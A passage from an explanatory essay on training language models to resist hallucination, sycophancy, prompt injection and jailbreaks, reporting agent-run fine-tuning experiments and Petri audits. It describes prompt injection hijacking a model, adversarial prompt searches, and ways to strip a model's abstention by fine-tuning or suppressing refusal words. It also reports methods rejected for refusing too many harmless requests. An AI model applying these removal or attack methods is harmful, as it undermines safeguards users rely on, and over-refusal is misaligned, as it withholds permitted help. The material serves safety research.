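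In a larger experiment, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in GLM-4-32B, guided by Petri scores. The best acceptable version closed 42.5% of the gap for concealed uncertainty but only 11.8% for misinformation. Another version closed 73.7% and 17.8% respectively, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Getting a model to admit uncertainty therefore seems easier than stopping it from stating falsehoods.

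### Training a model to check the claim

In a third behaviour in the study, a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. This resembles what Dutta and colleagues found with film scenes. The agents' best method closed 82% of the gap for Gemma 2 2B, and the average score in three-turn audits fell from 7.5 to 5.7.

The method addresses a weakness of simple consistency training, which could teach a model to ignore anything a user adds to a question. The agents planted a false statement in each training prompt, such as "the capital of Australia is Sydney", and trained the model to correct it. They paired this with an otherwise identical prompt in which the statement was true, and trained the model to accept it and continue. The model therefore couldn't do well by always disagreeing. This kind of training might help a model like Claude Opus 4, which resisted false references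 to Hitler in films but failed to confirm most of the real ones.

The way a model learns from such examples also seems to matter. In a separate set of runs on sycophancy, the agents could use any training data. They closed 4.5% of the gap when limited to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, 18.7% when they could also train the model to match all the word probabilities from a frozen copy of itself, and 26.4% with no restrictions. Each figure comes from one run on one small model, but the differences are large enough to suggest that simply adding correct replies to pressured prompts may not be the best approach.

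### One attack at a time

Training against one kind of attack may give little protection against others. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored the agents on only one test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack a model, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% on one related test and made the model worse on another, where the figure was −11.9%.

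They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different test. Every team improved on its own test, but the average change on the tests it hadn't seen was close to zero. Methods that were rejected because they made the model refuse too often scored especially well. On one test, they closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods.

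The researchers didn't run this experiment for hallucination, but the same could easily happen. A model trained only on SECA's rewordings might still fabricate in response to a physician's demand, since the rewordings disrupt its reasoning while the demand makes it more likely to answer. A test of adversarial training therefore needs at least one kind of attack that the training left out.

Higher benchmark scores didn't always mean better behaviour in conversation either. For the model that contradicted itself under pressure, a mid-ranked method had an average audit score of 5.4 (lower is better), about the same as the top-ranked method's 5.7. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model.

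### Why a hostile conversation is a weaker test than a search

The model that plays the user in Petri invents a scenario and can adapt to the replies, so it tests more than a fixed list of prompts does. But it has only a few turns, and unlike SECA, it doesn't use the target's probabilities to choose its words.

Training can look effective or ineffective depending on the number of attempts. Suppose training cuts the chance that any one prompt causes a fabrication from 10% to 1%, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one fabrication in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance per attempt. This formula gives these results.

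| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 270 | almost 100% | 93% |

A five-turn audit would show that the training removed most failures, while a full search would show almost no benefit. Both results would be correct, since the audit is closer to what an insistent user might experience and the search is closer to what a determined attacker could find.

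An audit also depends on the range of pressure the auditor applies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both played the user and scored the conversations, so the results would include few examples of any type of pressure it rarely generated. Anthropic, which released Petri, calls turning a model's behaviour into metrics "inherently reductive".

### Losing abstention by accident

After factuality training, developers usually add skills to a model with more reinforcement learning, and businesses fine-tune the result for their own tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they didn't test whether their improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Irpan and colleagues tested their models without any later training.

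Several results suggest that further training would undo some of the effect. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made Tülu 3 abstain less, and rewarding accuracy alone almost eliminated abstention in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Africa and Mani found that fine-tuning models on their own unselected replies weakened some of the faults that had been deliberately trained into them. A useful habit learned from similarly narrow training might fade in the same way.

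How easily a developer could restore abstention probably depends on what the later training changed. If it only made the model answer more often, the model would still have its internal signal of which questions it can answer correctly, and a small amount of retraining might be enough. The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* that expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then answered anyway fit this description. If the later training damaged the signal itself, the developer would have to rebuild it through further training.

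Retraining need not take much data or effort. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them closed 65% of the gap to perfect scores across ten behaviours, while the released model closed 72%. This suggests that developers could feasibly repeat such training after each major update, although the experiment didn't test whether it restores abstention that a model had learned and then lost.

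Consistency training alone would be a poor way to restore abstention. It trains the model to reply under pressure as it does to plain questions, so a model that no longer declines plain questions it can't answer would learn to fabricate under pressure as well. The developer would first have to restore abstention on plain questions.

Preventing the loss may be easier. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 63% included a safeguard for the model's existing abilities, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model or ordinary examples mixed into the new data. A business could protect abstention the same way, by supplementing its own training data with questions the model should decline to answer.

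Researchers could measure the loss by treating later fine-tuning as the attack in the retained gain. In an invented example, factuality training cuts hallucinations from 40% to 20%. A business then fine-tunes both the original model and the trained one on the same customer-service conversations, and their rates become 45% and 40%:

Retained gain = (45 − 40) / (40 − 20) = 0.25

The original model is needed for comparison because the new training might increase hallucination by itself. Repeating the test with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 conversations would show how much ordinary training it takes to remove the benefit. The researchers could then add abstention examples back and count how many the model needs to recover. If it needed far fewer than the first time, the later training probably hid the ability rather than erasing it.

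### Removing abstention on purpose

Someone who holds a model's weights can make it abstain less by fine-tuning it on examples that answer every question, including those it should decline. They may also be able to do this without training, by lowering the scores of the words that begin a refusal each time the model writes a reply. Removing the parts of a model that favour abstention, as Nguyen and colleagues did, can have a similar effect.

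Safeguards against accidental loss offer little protection against deliberate removal, because the person altering the model can leave them out. Factuality training could at most make removal slower or more expensive, and for many open-weight models an earlier version without the training is available. Customers of a product built on the altered model may not know that abstention has been removed.

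A company that keeps its weights private and offers fine-tuning as a service can mix abstention examples into each customer's data, compare the model's abstention rate before and after, and refuse to run a model that no longer abstains. With open weights, the people who buy or use the finished product would have to test the altered model themselves, because the original model's scores no longer apply to it.
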